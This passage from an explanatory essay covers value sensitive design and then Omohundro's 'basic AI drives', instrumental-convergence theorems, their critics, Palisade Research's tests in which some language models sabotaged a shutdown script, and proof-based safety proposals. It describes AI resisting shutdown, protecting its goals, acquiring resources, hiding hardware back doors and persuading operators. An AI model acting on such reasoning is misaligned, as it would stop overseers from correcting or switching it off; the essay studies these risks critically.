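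Her account agrees with the other evidence on the main points but is a little imprecise on the details. She said the court had approved the principles "a couple of years ago", but a notice from WSBA (2020), the state bar association, shows that the court had adopted them by September 2020, more than four years before the episode. Tech Policy Lab's *2021 Biennial Report* (2021) confirms that the committee took in the panels' feedback before it sent the text to the court. Friedman described the members of the fourth panel as court administrators, whereas the article calls them legal professionals. She also said many other states use Washington's principles as a model, but she named none.

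This is a better result than the cookie study produced, because a supreme court adopted the new text. The first drafters heard from about 200 contributors but made neither human touch nor language a separate principle. Perhaps it helps to show people a finished draft and ask what is wrong with it, although technology had also changed a great deal since 2004. The panels have an obvious weakness, because all three rural members worked in or around the law, so that panel included no laypeople. A principle in a court order also does not guarantee that a prisoner will hear bad news from a person, and somebody would have to visit the prisons to find out whether that happens.

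### Which values, and who decides?

The panels could tell the committee what people cared about, but not whether they were right to care about it. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value sensitive design gives designers no way to judge this. Interviews and surveys reveal what stakeholders value, some of which may be trivial or unjust. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren, who both contributed to the *Eight grand challenges* article, later made a similar case. They recommended that designers combine the method with a mid-level ethical theory, a set of principles more specific than a grand theory such as utilitarianism but general enough to apply to many projects.

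Friedman told StarTalk that the theories philosophers have proposed, based on consequences, rights and religious traditions, each fall short somewhere. People still have to build things in the meantime, so her method leaves room for an ethical theory without specifying which one. This is a good reply to anyone who wants the whole field to adopt one theory, but a weaker reply to Jacobs and Huldtgren, because a team could choose a theory for one project, say which it had chosen, and change its mind later.

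Tyson raised a harder case, saying that inventors in the American South 170 years ago might have thought it ethical to get more work out of slaves. Friedman replied that her method counts the people doing the work as legitimate stakeholders and includes their views without giving one side more power than another. That would have been a radical demand at the time, but even if planters and slaves had equal voices, a designer would still need a reason not to seek a compromise between them. Friedman's StarTalk answer doesn't give that reason, but in her written summary she holds that values such as dignity and justice have moral standing whether or not a particular group accepts them.

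That commitment has also drawn the opposite complaint. Friedman and Kahn had published a list of twelve values that often matter in design, including privacy, trust, autonomy, calmness and environmental sustainability. They offered these as examples, but Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected in 2009 that the list privileges those values over others. A designer who starts with a list may find the values on it and miss others that people would have raised unprompted. Research with older Australians, for instance, led Oliver Burmeister and two colleagues to propose adding freedom to the list.

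Borning, who had helped create the method, joined the critics in 2012. He and Michael Muller thought it should accept that values differ between cultures, and present any list of values as a prompt that comes from a particular context. They also wanted published studies to include more of what participants said and more about the researchers. Friedman and colleagues reported in 2020 that the field had taken up many of these proposals. For example, it became good practice to include a section disclosing the researchers' background, relation to the participants and relevant values.

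Manders-Huits wants the method to include more commitments, while Le Dantec wants designers to start with fewer assumptions, so a revision is unlikely to satisfy both. Disclosure is a reasonable compromise because it at least lets readers see whose judgement settled a question, but it does not change who has the power to settle it. Borning and four others concede in the *Eight grand challenges* article that the method's theory and projects had not directly addressed power, and that many projects assumed the organisations involved would support "doing the right thing". A firm that profits from tracking can listen to every stakeholder and still keep tracking people. Gebru and her co-authors had this kind of problem in mind when they asked for regulation of AI companies.

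### When the system keeps learning

Friedman said on StarTalk that designers should keep watching how people use a product after its release and treat whatever emerges as part of their responsibility. In her earlier summary, she also recommended building software flexible enough to change after release. Machine learning makes both monitoring and changing software harder, because these systems learn their rules from data.

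In 2021, Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel described two difficulties with systems that learn. People may not understand how a system learned what it did, so they cannot easily check which values its behaviour serves. A system that continues to adapt may also lose the values its designers gave it. Suppose a company builds a program to rank job applicants fairly, then lets it learn from managers' choices. If the managers prefer men, the program may start to rank men higher, even though nobody has changed the original design. In the terms of Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 paper, preexisting bias has entered a finished product, and emergent bias, once an occasional problem, can become routine.

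Umbrello and van de Poel proposed three changes to the method. Designers should start from an existing set of principles for socially beneficial AI and turn them into specific requirements. They should distinguish between values that a system must respect and values that it should promote. Their example is a COVID-19 contact-tracing app, which promotes public health but must also respect privacy. Finally, designers should continue their work throughout the system's life, monitoring it for unintended effects and redesigning it when necessary. The first change partly answers the complaint that the method does not say which values matter, but it does so by bringing back a list of principles.

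Jason Millar and Dave Miller, writing on algorithms in the *Eight grand challenges* article, add that a small group of designers can now affect very many people and can change a system's behaviour overnight with an update. Algorithms may also act too fast for anyone to monitor them in real time. Millar and Miller suggest it might be best to analyse such systems as stakeholders in their own right, which raises the awkward question of how to weigh a machine's "values" against a person's. A team can avoid that question by treating only people as stakeholders, and still study everything the algorithm does to them.

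Friedman's own contribution to language technology is more modest and easier to use. In 2018 she and the linguist Emily Bender proposed data statements, which accompany a collection of text or speech and record such things as why the collectors chose the material, which variety of a language it contains, and who the speakers and annotators were. A developer can then see that a system trained on, say, the speech of young Californians may serve elderly Scots badly. The Tech Policy Lab published a second version in 2021 and a third in 2024, and Angelina McMillan-Major worked on both. Bender and McMillan-Major, who are among Friedman's closest collaborators on AI, joined two co-authors in criticising FLI's pause letter in 2023.

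A data statement makes a bias easier to notice, but someone still has to act on it. Data statements are also much harder to write for the web text used to train a leading language model than for a collection of recorded conversations, because there is so much web text and nobody could list everyone who wrote it.

Most of the lab's evidence for its methods is that people have adopted them. By 2021 it had trained more than 100 people from over 45 organisations in Diverse Voices, and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from industry and civil society, had based a full-time job on the method. These figures show that people find the method attractive, but not that the resulting technology treats anyone better. Friedman and Vermaas acknowledged this gap in 2021, when they wrote that the question had moved from whether the method can work to how to do it well and what its effects are.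 They suggested collecting failed projects as well as successful ones, and testing whether stakeholders find the results more acceptable than those of ordinary design. For a chatbot, one could give two teams the same brief, have only one use the method, and ask the people the chatbot would affect to compare the results without knowing which team made which.

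## Steve Omohundro: why harmless goals can produce harmful AI

Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable AI would have reasons to resist anyone who tried to change it or switch it off, even if its only goal were to win at chess. Such resistance could prevent designers from following Friedman's advice to keep watching a product after its release and change it if something goes wrong.

Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted online in November 2007 and published in a conference volume in February 2008. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a goal-seeking system will have "unless explicitly counteracted". Nobody has to program it, and the system does not have to feel anything. The tendency follows from the goal, much as anyone who wants to become a surgeon has a reason to pass exams. Omohundro was predicting what would happen if designers did nothing about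 the drives, and he thought careful design could prevent the harm.

### The drives

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is the transcript of a short talk in which Omohundro presented the paper. He began by defining an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. He did not care what the goal was, or whether the system used neural networks or theorem provers.

Omohundro expected such a system to improve itself, because a better algorithm takes resources to develop only once and then helps with everything the system does afterwards. He thought it hopeless to forbid this. If engineers blocked access to the code, a capable system would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing itself, it might build a separate program with the improvements instead.

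Self-improvement is also risky for the system, because a small mistake could change its goal. It would therefore need to know exactly what its goals are and how to weigh them when they conflict. Economists represent this with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number showing how much an agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of an outcome *o*, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action *a*. For each action, the agent multiplies the two for every possible outcome and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

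Omohundro expected AI systems to end up with consistent preferences of this kind because inconsistent ones waste resources. Suppose someone would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. That person could drive around the loop forever, paying for fuel and never ending up better off. Rivals can exploit such inconsistencies, so markets and evolution tend to remove the ones being exploited. An AI that could inspect its own design might also remove those that no one had exploited yet.

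An agent that works this way has a reason to protect its utility function, because it uses its present function to judge any replacement. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined someone trying to make a chess robot play checkers as well. Suppose the robot would win 600 games of chess if left alone, or 300 of chess and 400 of checkers if it played both. Under the new goal it would count 700 wins, but it makes the decision under the old goal, which counts only chess wins, so it compares 600 with 300.

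There are exceptions. A system that expects an attack might adopt a desire for revenge and make it known, since the threat could deter the attacker. A very poor system might accept money to promote a company's products.

The remaining drives are simpler. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent this, perhaps by spreading copies of itself. More computing power would also help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, and nothing in its utility function counts against stealing them. Finally, it has a reason to waste as little of its resources as possible. Omohundro concluded that the robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

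Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the point about the off switch, while some people at his early lectures had responded by standing up, red in the face, and screaming.

### A worked example

Suppose a chess program wins 60% of its games, and its utility is the number of games it wins. It could play 1,000 games, but its operators plan to switch it off after 100. It can disable the switch, which takes as long as playing 10 games.

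| What the program does | Expected wins if all games count | Expected wins if only the first 100 count |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone, and the operators use it | 60 | 60 |
| Disables the switch | 594 | 54 |

If the operators had no plan to use the switch, leaving it alone would yield 600 expected wins and disabling it would yield 594. If they will use the switch with probability *p*, leaving it alone yields 600 − 540*p* expected wins, which is less than 594 whenever *p* is above 1 in 90. The program could therefore have a reason to disable the switch even if shutdown were unlikely.

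The incentive disappears if only the first 100 games count, although the program is just as capable as before. Limiting a goal is therefore one way to counteract a drive, but an incomplete one. If the operators wanted to switch the program off after 50 games, leaving the switch alone would yield 30 wins, and disabling it would still yield 54. An article in Scientific American makes the same point about a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The task is small, but the robot cannot complete it if somebody switches it off on the way.

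Omohundro recommended that designers also add cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a goal of using as few resources as possible would also limit an AI's growth, but few people would buy a machine with that goal.

### Before and after Omohundro

Others had made parts of this argument before Omohundro. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the Earth into computers to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, had been warning since the early 2000s that an AI could harm people without being hostile to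 them. Omohundro derived a list of such dangers from the standard economic theory of choice.

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis without consuming the planet's resources. This is only weak evidence against Minsky's worry, because he imagined a machine that could take whatever it needed. But it shows that a goal can be extremely difficult without requiring unlimited resources.

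The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, instrumental convergence, in 2012. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

### What the theorems establish

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tested the part of Omohundro's argument about resources in a mathematical model. They divided a universe into regions and gave an agent a utility function that adds up the value of each region's final state. The agent needs resources to act, and some actions yield more resources than they use, as building solar panels eventually does.

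Benson-Tilsen and Soares considered an agent that does not care what happens in one region. They proved that if the agent can profitably extract resources there, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy involves taking something from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

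They meant the neglected region to represent the part of the world where people live. Some earlier writers had argued that a powerful AI would trade with us or simply leave us alone, since space has plenty of resources. In the model, the agent trades only while it gains more from trade than from force, and it will exploit a region worth exploiting even when resources are plentiful elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admitted that the theorems were not difficult and would look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. They also noted that a maximiser with unlimited reasoning ability might find strategies that a real program would miss.

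In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked instead how many possible goals make it best for an agent to stay switched on. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and can either enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or settle in one of two rooms. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three places. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent does best to avoid it in the other four.

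Turner and colleagues proved similar but much more general results. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and showed that in many environments the best strategy under most reward functions is to keep options open. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, death leads to one frozen screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore the best strategy under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

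The proofs cover only agents that make the best possible choices in finite models. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results to many other ways of making decisions, provided that someone can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes by changing a setting. The extension partly answers the objection that no real system is optimal. It does not show which goals developers will give their systems, and Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good ones.

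### From useful to likely

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power is useful for many goals with the claim that many agents would pursue it. The first could be true without the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI threatens human survival, he argues, one would have to show that many systems would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would disempower humanity to get it.

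Thorstad also objects to the method of counting goals. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can only count sheep in slightly different ways. By the reasoning of Turner and colleagues, most reward functions would now favour entering Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to fix. But if a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. This is a good objection to inferring behaviour from the theorems, but it does not affect the chess example, which starts from one particular goal and counts wins.

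Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines what standard decision theory implies for an agent whose desires are assumed to be random. He finds a bias towards preserving those desires, as Omohundro expected, and another towards leaving less to chance. The second bias can work against seeking power. An action that opens up more choices later is part of more possible plans, but those plans are also less predictable. Gallow says he has no idea which effect will be stronger in a particular case.

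Other philosophers have tried to defend a more modest claim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the idea of power as a convergent goal contains an important truth, but adds that in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others, so the thesis yields no prediction in those cases. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives a reason for an AI to remove human control without assuming anything about how goals are distributed, but concedes that this yields "an incentive, not a prediction". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power but do not usually destroy their competitors.

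In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the drive to preserve goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal is not being irrational, because it then no longer needs the means to achieve it. They are right about the moment of change. But the chess robot decides beforehand, while it still values only chess, and an agent that plans ahead by expected utility would count the wins it would lose by giving up that goal.

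A more basic objection is that real systems may not maximise a utility function at all. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a Utrecht University project, points out that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the space of moves it searches. An ordinary chess engine has no representation of a power cable, so it could not plan to protect one. This refutes the example if it is taken literally, but it is a weaker reply for language models that act as agents, since they can read about their own off switch and edit files on the computer that runs them.

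Thorstad expects language models to be safer than Omohundro's chess robot for another reason. He told GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows that it did not take the goal as literally as the robot would, but is much weaker evidence of what a model would do partway through a long task with real tools.

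### Trying to switch off a language model

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested this more directly in work published in 2025 and 2026. In the basic test, a language model solved a series of simple math problems on a computer it could control. Partway through, it was notified that the computer would soon shut down, and it could find and edit the shutdown script. Some models often sabotaged the script so that they could finish the problems, in some cases even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. Others rarely or never did, and the rates varied greatly with the wording of the instructions.

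Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in 2025. The models had received two instructions, to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, but nobody had told them which took priority. When the researchers specified that the shutdown did, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade also found that clearer instructions helped, but some models in its experiments still interfered.

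The ambiguity explanation counts against the idea that these models have a survival instinct, but Omohundro never claimed that AI would need one to resist shutdown. His chess program disables the switch so that it can win more games, much as a model might disable a script so that it can solve more problems. If a clear instruction stops the model, that instruction has explicitly counteracted the drive. The cases where a clear instruction doesn't stop it are more worrying, though a few artificial puzzles cannot show how often a model would resist in ordinary use.

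AI companies have begun writing down such priorities. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal reported in September 2026, requires them to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement addresses the conflict in Palisade's tests, where the model could finish its work only by interfering with its shutdown. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it was too early to tell whether its models would comply.

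### Proofs and physical limits

Omohundro told StarTalk that safe technology has to rest on the laws of physics and mathematical proof, because a sufficiently powerful AI might subvert anything else. He therefore does not want to rely on a model's obedience. His website, Self-Aware Systems, describes an earlier version of this idea, the "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy", which is based on the limits that proof and cryptography place even on a superintelligence.

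*Provably Safe Systems*, his 2023 paper with Tegmark, develops the plan. A proof can cover every case the mathematics describes, while testing covers only the cases somebody tried. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but a small program that people understand can check it. People could therefore use the proof without trusting the AI that found it or following every step. This also helps with Moor's worry about calculations too long to inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend the approach to hardware, so that a chip would run only programs proven to meet its owner's rules.

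*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) divides the task into three parts. Engineers need a mathematical model of the world that the AI will affect, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a probability rather than a certainty.

Omohundro wanted limits on AI built into hardware because anyone can download powerful open models, including people who ignore ethical guidelines. On StarTalk, he said that we would need AI to design this hardware. When one of the hosts remarked that this meant asking AI to design its own prison cell, Omohundro agreed. He said that he would not give the job to an AI agent, which might hide a back door, but that proof could give people an absolute guarantee about the design.

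He was also hopeful about the mathematics. He said several groups were building superhuman AI mathematicians and expected them to reach the level of graduate students by the end of 2024. Within two or three years, he thought, people could use such systems to design technology they could be very confident in.

AI's mathematical ability has developed on schedule, and it can now find and formalise proofs far harder than most engineers would ever need. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% came with code for checking the proofs. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, which a checker catches when it occurs inside a formal proof. In November, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Anthropic and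 OpenAI each released a machine-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s.

The same progress has made cryptography look like a less dependable barrier. Nobody has proved that the codes in common use are unbreakable. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, on some of the mathematical problems behind newer codes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, found that the attack did not break the current American standards but expected it to improve.

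Safety proofs also need a precise definition of harm, which mathematical skill alone cannot supply. Before the VP ≠ VNP proofs, experts had agreed for decades on what had to be proved, but there is no agreed definition of what it means for a robot not to harm anyone. To prove that a laboratory robot will never make a poison, someone would first have to define every poison, including those that chemists have not discovered.

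Even a correct proof applies to the real world only where its assumptions hold. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could repeatedly access some memory cells to change data in nearby cells that it had no permission to modify, because the cells on a chip disturb one another electrically. A proof that assumed cells could not affect one another would still have been valid, but it would not have protected the computer from this attack.

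Engineers can specify narrower properties more precisely. They might prove that a switch cuts the power whatever the software does, as long as the circuit matches their model. The chess robot could then not disable the switch in code. It might still persuade its operator not to press the switch, and nobody has a mathematical definition of undue persuasion.
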